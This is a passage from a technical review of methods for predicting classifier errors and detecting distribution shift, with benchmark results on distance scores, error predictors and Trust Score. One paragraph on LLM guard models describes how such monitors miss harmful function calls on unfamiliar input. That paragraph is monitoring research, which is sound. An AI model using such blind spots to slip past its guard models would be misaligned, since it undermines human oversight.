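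Elder and colleagues instead used drift classifiers to estimate how far wrong another model's predictions might be. That model predicted a classifier's accuracy on a batch of unlabelled data. For each batch, they trained three random forests to distinguish the new data from labelled test data. One used the original features, another used derived features such as the proxies' probabilities, and the third used both.

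They also projected the data onto the first principal component and measured how much its histogram differed between the two sets. The histogram covered only the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it was designed to detect shifts in the bulk of the data, not a few extreme inputs.

Their experiments used fifteen public tabular data sets, including loans, bank marketing and network attacks. Because tables with enough natural drift are hard to find, they simulated drift. They split the data at a threshold on one feature, then drew the training data and the new data from the two sides in different proportions. At the extremes, all the training data came from one side and all the new data from the other. They also trained another model on these simulations to put an interval around the predicted accuracy of a batch.

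Elder and colleagues scored the intervals with a cost that penalised each point by which an interval was too narrow nine times as heavily as each point by which it was too wide. If the predicted accuracy was 90 per cent, give or take 3 points, and the true accuracy was 80 per cent, the interval fell 7 points short and cost 6.3. If the true accuracy was 89 per cent, the interval was 2 points wider than necessary and cost 0.2. They then tested what happened when the interval model used features from only one source:

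| Source of features | Cost relative to using all features |
|---|---|
| Drift classifiers | 1.16 |
| Proxy models | 1.21 |
| Model that predicts accuracy | 1.25 |
| Monitored classifier's own output | 1.30 |
| All sources | 1.00 |

The drift classifiers were the most useful single source, although the differences between neighbouring rows are small. All the sources together did better than any one alone, so they must have contained partly different information. The principal-component feature was not tested separately.

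The ablation concerns uncertainty about the accuracy of a whole batch, not individual errors. An accuracy prediction learned from old data is less trustworthy when the new data look different, so it makes sense that drift helped set the width of the interval. Drift could do this even if it didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

### Learning from past errors

Error predictors directly estimate whether a single answer is wrong. Researchers were trying to predict classifiers' mistakes by the mid-1990s, according to Qiu and Miikkulainen in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*. The basic procedure is to run the classifier on labelled inputs, mark each answer as right or wrong, and train a second model to predict the mark.

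A classifier makes few errors on the data it was trained on, so an error predictor trained on the same data has few mistakes to learn from. For example, the CIFAR-10 network got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and those mistakes may not resemble the ones it makes on new images. Using separate labelled data solves this problem, but those labels are then not available for training the classifier.

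Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, trained the classifier and the error predictor on separate data. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images into 30,000 for the classifier, 10,000 for the error predictor and 10,000 for tuning. The classifier was 90.4 per cent accurate, slightly below the 92.5 per cent reported for the same design trained on all 50,000 images.

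Their predictor is "white-box", meaning it uses the classifier's internal layers as well as its output. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the image's class from that layer alone. They then trained the error predictor on the probabilities from all 17 probes. If the early probes assign the highest probability to "cat" and the final output is "dog", for example, the predictor can learn whether that pattern tends to accompany a mistake.

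The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. In the noisy condition, 30 per cent of the training labels were replaced with wrong ones, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 77.4 per cent. The test labels were always correct. In the mixed test, Chen and colleagues added images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the network had not been trained on, and counted every answer to them as wrong.

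| Score | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Clean labels, mixed test | Noisy labels, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Error predictor using only the output | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Error predictor using all probes | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

An error predictor with 10,000 extra labelled images and access to every layer gave no measurable improvement over softmax confidence when the labels were clean. The improvement was large with noisy labels, and most of it required the internal layers. The experiment suggests that an error predictor helps when something has made the classifier's confidence unreliable. The predictor's advantage was about the same with and without foreign images.

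### Error predictors that report their own uncertainty

Qiu and Miikkulainen argue that an error predictor built as an ordinary neural network may give a random input a random error score, with no sign that the score is unreliable. Their method, RED, instead uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for a new input from the values at similar training inputs. It also gives a variance for each prediction, which grows as similar training inputs become scarcer.

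RED predicts a correction to softmax confidence. The target score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the correction is the target minus the confidence. Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on a new input, and the ten most similar training inputs had the same confidence but only seven correct answers. The correction was +0.10 for each right answer and −0.90 for each wrong one, which averages −0.20. Adding this to the new input's confidence gives 0.70. RED's Gaussian process uses a weighted version of this average, in which two inputs count as similar if they have similar features, similar class probabilities, or both.

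When an input is far from all the training data, its feature similarity to them falls almost to zero. The correction then depends only on training inputs with similar class probabilities, and the variance rises. RED can therefore provide a score and a warning that the score has little support. A high variance is a kind of distance score, but it indicates how much to trust the error predictor, not whether the classifier is wrong.

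Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with seven other methods on 125 small public data sets. RED had the best average rank by AUROC for detecting errors, 1.65 out of 8, followed by softmax confidence at 2.80. The two methods that use neural networks to predict errors ranked much lower, at 5.71 and 5.97. An error predictor can therefore do worse than the classifier's own confidence, even though it learns from the classifier's mistakes. Average ranks do not show how large the differences in AUROC were.

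*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) presents the Risk Advisor, which trains ten error predictors on the classifier's training data. Each is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, trained with a different random seed and on random subsamples of the data. Their predictions should therefore be similar where training examples are plentiful and differ where examples are scarce.

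Lahoti and colleagues use agreement between the predictors to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is 1 when the probability is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. If all ten predictors give an error probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5, and both the average and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1. The uncertainty is then entirely aleatoric, as it would be where classes overlap. If five predictors give 0.05 and five give 0.95, the average still has an entropy of 1, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.29. The remaining 0.71 is epistemic, because it comes from disagreement between the predictors.

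The final risk score is the average error probability plus its entropy. The score rises until the error probability reaches two thirds and then falls, so an input that is certain to be misclassified gets a lower score (1) than one with an error probability of 0.5 (1.5). This should matter little when errors are rare, but it could matter under a shift that makes most answers wrong.

Lahoti and colleagues tested the Risk Advisor on real shifts in tabular data. They trained classifiers on data about white wines and tested them on white and red wines, and trained others on data from American heart patients and tested them on patients from four countries. They also trained classifiers on census records without women and on law school records without Black candidates, then tested them on records that included these groups. The table gives AUROCs for one type of classifier, a small neural network.

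| Test | Errors: softmax confidence | Errors: risk score | Unfamiliar group: epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Heart disease | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Census income | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Law school | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The risk score detected errors better than the classifier's own confidence did in 15 of the 16 combinations of four classifier types and these four shifts, though often by only 0.01 to 0.04. The gains were also small for image classifiers tested without a shift, at most 0.02.

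In the census test, the risk score detected errors reasonably well although the epistemic uncertainty hardly separated women from men. Lahoti and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty always recognised the unfamiliar group better than chance, but their results include an AUROC of 0.48 for a support vector machine on the census records. In the wine test, by contrast, the unfamiliar group was much easier to detect than the errors. Recognising the shift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the errors.

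Epistemic uncertainty was useful for choosing which inputs to label next. When Lahoti and colleagues retrained a heart-disease classifier with the 20 per cent of a reserve set that had the highest epistemic uncertainty, its accuracy on patients from the unfamiliar group rose from about 60 to 90 per cent. When they chose examples by other scores, accuracy was around 70 per cent, even with twice as many examples.

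### Density and one-class scores as inputs

An error predictor can use a distance score as one input among several and learn how much weight to give it. Elder and colleagues built such a predictor for the accuracy estimates described above. For each input, it combined

- the classifier's highest probability, the gap between its two highest, their entropy, and how common the predicted class was in the test data;
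- the highest probability and the gap from each of the three proxies;
- the score of a one-class support vector machine fitted to the training inputs;
- a density estimate from a six-dimensional UMAP embedding, with a separate Gaussian KDE for each class and the highest of the densities as the result.

A gradient boosting machine and a logistic regression learned to predict from these features whether each answer on a labelled test set was right. On new data with simulated drift, the combined predictor had an AUROC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.73 for a score based on confidence alone. Two other learners using the same features reached 0.77 and 0.78, so the gain did not depend on one particular learner.

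There was no ablation without the density and one-class scores, so their contribution to the error predictor is unclear. The proxies' probabilities could account for the whole gain. UMAP is also a questionable choice for finding unfamiliar inputs, since it can place them in dense parts of the map. The comparison with confidence was slightly unfair, because the confidence score gave the same value to every input in a bin of width 0.1, so answers with confidences of 0.91 and 0.99 were tied. Raw softmax confidence keeps these differences and might have ranked the errors better.

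*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a monitor that combines nine kinds of measure. Some use only the classifier's output, such as softmax confidence and entropy. Others compare the input with the training data, such as the share of the input's features outside their usual range and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. Several compare the classifier with other models. One of these is designed to run from 1, when a checking model confidently agrees with the classifier, to −1, when it confidently disagrees. Another counts how many of the input's nearest training examples (19 by default in the tabular experiments) the classifier assigns to the same class as the input.

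A random forest uses these measures to decide whether to reject the answer. The forest never receives the original features, so it can learn from some data sets and work on others. Khokhar and colleagues trained it on more than 13 million right and wrong answers from nine supervised classifiers of tabular data on 26 data sets, then tested it on five other data sets. They repeated this with five different divisions of the data. An engineer can apply the finished monitor to a new classifier without first collecting that classifier's errors, though most of the measures still need the classifier's training data.

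The 2026 article extends an earlier conference paper, which covered only supervised classifiers. It adds image classifiers and unsupervised classifiers, which learn to separate normal from abnormal inputs without labels. The models used to check the unsupervised classifiers include a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest. A one-class model is also a proxy here, because it and the monitored classifier both decide whether an input is normal.

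Khokhar and colleagues report that SPROUT rejected every wrong answer in some cases. A monitor could also do this by rejecting every answer, so they also measure the share of rejected answers that were wrong.

### When the error predictor meets new data

The main objection to error predictors is that they learn from past errors, and a shift may produce errors of a new kind. Under covariate shift, however, the chance that a fixed classifier is wrong on a given input stays the same, so an error predictor that had learned this chance for every possible input would remain correct. Real predictors have little information about regions with few examples, so they face the same problem there as the classifier they monitor.

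Replacing the input with a few summary scores can also hide a change in how those scores relate to error. Suppose that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time on the old scanner and 55 per cent of the time on the new one. A predictor that uses only confidence will still estimate a 10 per cent chance of error on the new scanner. The blood-cell classifiers became overconfident in a similar way on other equipment. Adding a distance score can help the predictor distinguish the two situations, but only if its training data include unfamiliar inputs with known labels.

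Elder and colleagues simulated drift in a set of loan records by splitting the loans at a particular interest rate and varying the mix of high-rate and low-rate loans. Their prediction of the classifier's accuracy stayed close to the truth across most mixtures. It became unreliable under extreme drift, when the training data and the new data came almost entirely from opposite sides of the split.

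One way to prepare for this is to train on simulated shifts. Elder and colleagues trained their interval model on drift simulated in other data sets, then applied it to a data set it had not been trained on. For their best accuracy predictor, intervals based on the usual standard error had an average cost of 2.41. Rescaling them using simulated drift reduced the cost to 1.77, and the full interval model reduced it to 1.33. The benefit carried over to a second kind of simulated drift, which removed 50 to 70 per cent of the inputs in part of the data, either those most similar or those least similar to a randomly chosen input. For that drift, the corresponding costs were 1.75, 1.15 and 0.97.

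This is good evidence that simulated shifts help to set reliable intervals for the accuracy of a batch. It is weaker evidence about single errors, because the predictor that scored individual answers was trained on test data without simulated drift. Both simulations changed only how often existing inputs occurred. They could make a rare kind of loan common, but they could not add inputs missing from the data set, such as images from a new scanner or cells of an unknown type. A laboratory could prepare an error predictor for a new scanner by altering the brightness and colour of labelled images and recording where the classifier fails, but the benefit would depend on how closely those alterations resembled the real change.

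## Distance scores compared with the classifier's own confidence

Error predictors usually combine several scores, so their results rarely show how well each score would work alone. To justify replacing softmax confidence with a distance score, an engineer needs evidence that the distance score ranks the classifier's errors better. In comparisons so far, the results differ between familiar inputs, covariate shift and new classes.

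### Familiar inputs

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared softmax confidence with eight other scores on six collections of medical images, from kidney cells to chest X-rays. It covered only errors on the kinds of image the classifiers were trained on. None of the eight scores was consistently better than softmax confidence, and the same was true of those retested on two other network designs.

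Two of the eight scores use distance. TrustScore, a ratio of distances to training images of different classes, did well on four collections but clearly worse than softmax confidence on the kidney cells and on one set of chest X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the embeddings of those two collections separated the classes less well, which fits the earlier argument that distance predicts errors poorly where classes overlap. The other score, DUQ, measures the distance to the centre of each class and requires a specially trained network. An engineer would have had little reason to use that network on breast ultrasound images, where it was only 56 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary one.

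Bernhardt and colleagues also explain why an overconfident classifier can still rank its errors well. They simulated two models that gave identical answers. The first model's confidence matched its chance of being right, and the second had the same confidence values compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors because compressing the values did not change their order. Overconfidence alone is therefore not a reason to prefer a distance score. Another score can improve on the ranking only if the classifier is more confident in some wrong answers than in some right ones.

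Jaeger and colleagues covered a wider range of conditions in their benchmark, FD-Shifts. Its distance score is the Mahalanobis distance in the embedding of a vision transformer, a type of image network, trained on ImageNet before learning the task. On familiar test images, softmax confidence had a lower AURC than the distance score on all six data sets, including 0.95 against 1.48 on CIFAR-10, 14.2 against 21.4 on CIFAR-100 and 86.1 against 188 on photographs from wildlife cameras. The benchmark multiplies AURC by 1,000, so 14.2 means that 1.42 per cent of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over all coverages.

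A larger comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), reached the same conclusion about familiar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores on four image collections, using the convolutional network VGG-13 and a vision transformer. For each condition, they ranked the scores over many tests and reported the group whose ranks did not differ significantly from the best. On familiar images, scores computed from the class probabilities dominated this group for both networks.

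### Corruptions and new sites

Covariate shift did not help distance scores in FD-Shifts, although it might be expected to, since the classifier makes more errors and the inputs are less familiar. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the vision transformer under every covariate shift in the benchmark.

| Shift | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, new conditions | 70.6 | 170 |
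| BREEDS, new kinds of object within each class | 105 | 159 |
| Camelyon17 tissue, new hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, new kinds of object within each class | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.77 | 16.0 |

BREEDS is a collection of photographs sorted into broad classes. Its test images show subtypes of those classes that were missing from training, such as a breed of ape in the class "ape". The corruptions include 15 types of damage at five strengths.

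Softmax confidence did better than the distance score in all six tests. At the new hospital, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 6.3 per cent when they were selected by confidence and 9.5 per cent when they were selected by distance. This is probably because a change of hospital moves the embeddings of correctly and incorrectly classified patches alike, so both receive larger distances. The class probabilities can still show which patches lie near the boundary between tumour and normal tissue.

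This is strong evidence against plain Mahalanobis distance, but it covers only one distance score on one type of network. Ramalho and Miranda's results for distorted photographs, from a convolutional network, also favoured softmax confidence, but only narrowly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test covariate shift. All their shifted images came from separate collections, such as textures and house numbers, and they counted them as foreign.

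### New classes

Distance scores do better when the unfamiliar inputs belong to no known class. The next table shows seven of the new-class tests in FD-Shifts, again with AURC multiplied by 1,000. Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified familiar images from these tests, so every error was a prediction on an image from a new class.

| Training data | Foreign images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
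|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 456 | 470 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 208 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 404 | 410 |
| House numbers | Digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
| Wildlife photographs | Animals left out of training | 267 | 360 |

Mahalanobis distance did better than the classifier's own confidence in most of the benchmark's new-class tests. It was slightly worse at separating photographs from house numbers, even though the two look very different, and much worse on unknown animals. The TinyImageNet results may also overstate its performance. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, on which the vision transformer was first trained, so the embedding may already have represented those images well.

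Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier divided their foreign collections into near, middle and far groups, according to how much they differed from the training images in the embedding of a separate network, CLIP. For VGG-13, the best scores for near collections were mostly the largest raw class score and energy. For middle and far collections, the leading group shifted towards scores that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call "geometry-aware". This could suggest that distance from the training data becomes the best warning once a shift is large enough, but the three main scores of this kind measure something else:

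- CTM, in the version they used, is the cosine of the angle between an input's embedding and the nearest class's weight vector in the last layer. Doubling the length of the embedding leaves it unchanged, and it uses no training examples.
- fDBD averages the distances from the embedding to the boundaries between the predicted class and the other classes, then divides by the distance to the average training embedding. If the average distance to the boundaries is 6, the score is 0.6 at a distance of 10 from the training average and 0.3 at a distance of 20. A low score is the warning.
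- NNGuide multiplies energy by a measure of how closely the embedding's direction matches those of its nearest training examples, weighted by the examples' own energy.

Two of these scores therefore use distance from the training data, but both combine it with information about the classifier's decision. For VGG-13, plain Mahalanobis distance was rarely in the leading group. Scaling every embedding to length 1 before computing the distance improved results in 93 per cent of these comparisons, but the distance was still rarely in that group.

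Distance scores did better with the vision transformer. Its leading groups included reconstruction errors and residuals, which measure how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data. For the middle group of foreign collections, the reconstruction error of a nonlinear version of PCA was among the top scores for three of the four training sets. In a separate test on 47 ImageNet networks, the length-scaled Mahalanobis distance was the best score in 34 per cent of the comparisons, more than any other score, while the unscaled version was best in only 6 per cent.

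Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to the arrangement of the training embeddings. In VGG-13, each class's embeddings clustered tightly around a direction that nearly matched the class's weights in the last layer. The match was much weaker in the vision transformer. Across both kinds of model, detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar arrangements.

They then trained a model to recommend scores for a new network from eight measurements of its embedding, with no need for foreign images. After training on VGG-13 networks, the model recommended about eight of the 22 scores for each of 56 ResNet-18 networks. The best score on each shortlist closed 55 to 80 per cent of the gap between CTM and the best of all 22. However, an engineer would still have to pick one of the eight, and on ImageNet networks and vision transformers a random shortlist of the same length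 did about as well. So there is no reliable way yet to tell in advance whether a distance score will suit a particular network.

### Familiar errors and foreign inputs together

A deployed classifier can receive both foreign inputs and difficult familiar ones, so a test should include both. Li and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with foreign ones. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for each score used alone, with accepted foreign images counted as errors. The CIFAR-100 classifier was ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and the ImageNet classifier was DeiT-B, a vision transformer. Collections of foreign images are labelled "near" if they resemble the training images and "far" if they don't.

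| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
| ViM | 271 | 359 | 300 | 140 |

ViM adds the part of the embedding outside the main directions of the training data to the classifier's raw scores. ViM and the nearest-neighbour distance beat softmax confidence only for CIFAR-100 with far collections. In the other three columns, confidence was the best of the four scores, though its lead over Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet with far collections was tiny. The distance scores lost much of the advantage they have in tests with foreign images only, because they also had to rank the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

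### Text classifiers and language models

The same distance scores also apply to the embeddings a text classifier produces. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) includes Mahalanobis distance and two other density scores, one of which uses a KDE. It describes such scores as good at detecting unfamiliar texts but useful only "in some cases" for choosing which answers to accept. They also take little compute, because the classifier processes each text only once, whereas some uncertainty methods run it repeatedly.

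Language models that write free text do not choose from a fixed set of classes, so a distance score cannot compare the input with its predicted class. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual solution, which treats all the training texts as one group and measures the Mahalanobis distance from its centre. Earlier work on encoder-decoder models measured this distance at the last layer of the encoder and of the decoder, but more recent work suggests that middle layers may be better for decoder-only models.

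*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tests scores of this kind against hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. It averages the model's internal embeddings over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. This averaging can hide a small error, a problem that image classifiers do not have. If the only error in a 50-token answer is a one-token year, that token contributes only a fiftieth of the average, so the distance may barely change.

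Some texts are also unusual in general without being unusual for the task. Relative Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by subtracting the distance to a large collection of general text. Suppose one answer has a squared distance of 40 from the task's training texts and 35 from general text, while another has squared distances of 30 and 10. The first answer is less familiar by the plain score, but the relative scores are 5 and 20, which make the second less familiar. The subtraction serves a similar purpose to the density ratios that Le Lan and Dinh recommend.

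Unfamiliar text can cause serious errors in guard models, which are classifiers that label a language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a guard model that has seen only safe function calls (commands to other software). It may label all function calls as safe and so miss a harmful one. In the paper's experiments, guard models often failed on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and a small guard model combined with OOD detectors outperformed a guard model 20 times as large. This is good evidence for adding an OOD detector, but it doesn't show that the detector would outperform the guard model's own confidence. The paper also acknowledges that unusual but harmless texts could cause false alarms.

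### Detecting the shift or detecting the error

Whether a distance score beats confidence can depend on what the test counts as a correct alarm. Take the earlier example of a classifier that makes 40 errors on 800 familiar inputs and 60 on 200 shifted ones. Suppose a distance detector and a confidence detector each raise 220 alarms:

| | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on shifted inputs | 180 | 100 |
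| Alarms on familiar inputs | 40 | 120 |
| Alarms on wrong answers | 56 | 75 |
| Correct alarms if the target is shift | 82% | 45% |
| Correct alarms if the target is error | 25% | 34% |

In a test of OOD detection, the distance detector does much better. Flagging a shifted input counts as a success even if the classifier labelled it correctly, and flagging a familiar input counts as a false alarm even if the classifier got it wrong. In a test of error detection, the confidence detector does better. But if the 200 shifted inputs belonged to new classes, the classifier would get all of them wrong, and the distance detector would catch 182 of 240 errors while the confidence detector caught 130. Much of the disagreement between published comparisons could come from such differences in the tests.

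Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite two medical benchmarks whose results appear to conflict. One found that no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure, while the other found that scores computed from embeddings performed best. Both results can be true, because the second benchmark measured OOD detection rather than failure detection.

Guérin and colleagues warn that good results for OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, because such tests count it as correct when a detector accepts familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Across their 54 settings, the outside-the-box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the classifier's errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar images.

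The choice of training images for a detector also depends on its target. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should treat every training image as familiar, including those the classifier gets wrong. For detecting errors, Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out the misclassified images because they can stretch the boundary around a class. Leaving them out of a simple version of outside-the-box raised the average share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68 per cent. The gain was small but consistent across the settings.

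*Out-of-model-scope detection* means detecting inputs that a particular classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to camera-based aircraft landing, likewise describes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

### The share of foreign inputs

The number of foreign inputs in a test can also determine which score performs better. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 familiar inputs wrong, and an engineer sets the thresholds so that a confidence detector and a distance detector each accept 800 of the 900 correct answers. The confidence detector also accepts 20 of the 100 errors and 20 per cent of foreign inputs, while the distance detector accepts 60 of the errors but 5 per cent of foreign inputs.

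With 100 foreign inputs, the confidence detector accepts 40 wrong answers in total and the distance detector accepts 65. With the same detectors and 1,000 foreign inputs, the totals are 220 and 110. Distance becomes the better choice above about 267 foreign inputs. Benchmarks often take their foreign images from large existing collections, so the proportion of foreign images in a benchmark may be very different from that in a hospital, where most images might show known cell types.

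AURC also depends on the share of foreign inputs, so values can be compared directly only between scores tested on the same mixture of inputs. If familiar errors are left out, a perfect score has an AURC, multiplied by 1,000, of 153 when half the inputs are foreign and 403 when three quarters are. An AURC of 404 for house numbers and 208 for TinyImageNet therefore does not show that house numbers were harder to detect.

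### Settings, rounding and thresholds

Softmax confidence has no settings to tune, but many other scores do. Li and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest AUROC on a validation set of both familiar and foreign images. An engineer who does not know which foreign inputs to expect could not tune a distance score as well, so the few results in which distance scores did better may be optimistic. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned their scores on familiar images only, which is closer to what an engineer could do before a shift occurs.

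Rounding can put softmax confidence at a disadvantage. Computers usually store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1. In a two-class task, a lead of 18 in the raw scores and a lead of 25 both give a confidence of exactly 1 after rounding, so confidence can no longer rank one answer above the other. Jaeger and colleagues found that such rounding affected 82 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images for the vision transformer. The AUROC of its confidence for detecting errors was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. A distance score with an AUROC of 0.90 would therefore beat the 32-bit confidence but lose to the 64-bit one. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers, or dividing the raw scores by a constant before applying the softmax function.

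Thresholds raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues propose two measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, for systems that check separately for foreign inputs and doubtful answers. DS stands for double scoring, because an answer has to pass a threshold on each of two scores. DS-F1 balances two quantities:

- precision, the share of accepted answers that are right answers to familiar inputs;
- recall, the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly.

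DS-F1 is the best balance of precision and recall that any pair of thresholds gives on the test data. Recall depends partly on the classifier's accuracy, so a classifier that is right on 77 per cent of familiar inputs cannot have a DS-F1 above 0.87, even with perfect detectors.

DS-AURC takes the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds gives at each share of familiar inputs the system might accept. For example, if three pairs each accept half the familiar inputs and have error rates of 9, 12 and 15 per cent, DS-AURC uses 9. Adding a second score can never make either measure worse, because its threshold can be set so that the score has no effect. A small improvement is therefore weak evidence that the second score would help in practice, where nobody can use the test labels to choose the thresholds.

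To test how much this matters, Li and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, then applied them to handwritten digits. The additional score was ReAct, which limits unusually large values in the embedding before the classifier computes its class scores. ReAct is not a distance score, but any score that needs a threshold has the same difficulty.

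| Scores used | F1, thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 | F1, best thresholds for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores was only 1.1 points better than using ReAct alone when the thresholds were chosen on the wrong kind of foreign image. Choosing them on the right kind would have added another 5.9 points.

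## Distance to the predicted class, combined with confidence

A distance score can compare an input with all the training data or only with the training examples of the predicted class. Distance from all the data measures how unusual the input is overall, while distance from the predicted class can be large even for an ordinary input if it is unusual for its predicted label.

Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate, with training lymphocytes at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and training neutrophils at 8, 9 and 10. The classifier labels a new cell at 1.5 as a neutrophil. The nearest training cell is only 0.5 away, so a score based on all the training data gives no warning. But the nearest training neutrophil is 6.5 away, which suggests the label is wrong.

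Such a clear contradiction is unlikely in a classifier's last embedding, because the classifier computes its class scores from that embedding and would normally call a cell at 1.5 a lymphocyte. It is more likely if the engineer measures distance in an earlier layer or in a separate network. A basic difficulty for the approach is that the better an embedding separates the classes, the more the distance to the predicted class may repeat the information in softmax confidence.

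### Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turn the comparison into a ratio. They first remove unusual examples from each class. For every training example, they find the smallest radius that contains k examples of its class, counting the example itself, and then discard up to a share α of the class, starting with the examples that have the largest radii. They used k = 10 and chose α by cross-validation.

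This filter protects the score from stray and mislabelled examples. Suppose someone had mislabelled a training cell at 2.5 as a neutrophil. The new cell at 1.5 would then seem to be only 1 away from the neutrophils. With k = 2, the mislabelled cell has a radius of 5.5, while the three real neutrophils each have a radius of 1. With α = 0.25, the filter removes one of these four cells, the mislabelled one.

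The Trust Score of an input is then

(distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class),

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest remaining example. A low score is the warning. The table shows some scores for the example, after filtering.

| Position of new cell | Predicted class | Distance to lymphocytes | Distance to neutrophils | Trust Score |
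|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | lymphocyte | 0.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 1.5 | neutrophil | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.08 |
| 5.5 | neutrophil | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | neutrophil | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |

The score is below 1 exactly when some other class is closer than the predicted one. In that case, a nearest-neighbour classifier using the filtered data would give a different label, so Trust Score is a graded version of disagreement with a proxy model. It does not measure how unfamiliar an input is. The cell at 20 is far from all the training data, but it scores higher than the cell halfway between the classes. The score would approach 1 for a cell even farther out, because the two distances would be nearly equal.

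Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the score. They assume that if an input is closer to one class's dense region than to another's by a large enough factor, the closer class is the more probable label. Suppose, for example, that the smaller distance must be less than 0.8 times the larger. With unlimited data, a Trust Score below 0.8 then means that the classifier's label differs from that of the best possible classifier, and a score above 1.25 means that the two labels are the same. Scores in between guarantee nothing, and this range is wider with limited data.

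The guarantee is about agreement with the best possible classifier, not correctness. In the earlier example of an ambiguous region, where 60 per cent of inputs have the more common label, the best possible classifier is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues say that their theorem does not guarantee that the score can predict misclassification, only that it can identify unreasonable decisions.

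The guarantee also needs far more data in high dimensions. The bound on the method's error in locating a dense region includes a term proportional to n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of training examples and D the number of dimensions. Halving this term takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about a million times as much in ten. If the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, D is the dimension of that surface, so far fewer examples can be enough for real data.

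In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, Trust Score did best on small tabular data sets. On five public data sets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions as classifiers, it identified both right and wrong answers more precisely than the classifier's own confidence. Its advantage shrank as a network trained on handwritten digits became more accurate. On larger image collections, it did little or no better than confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result".

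High dimension is probably not the only reason for this. Jiang and colleagues also used PCA to reduce an embedding to 20 coordinates before computing the score, but this made little difference. The networks may already have used most of the information about class membership that the distances contain.

### Useful scores that add nothing to each other

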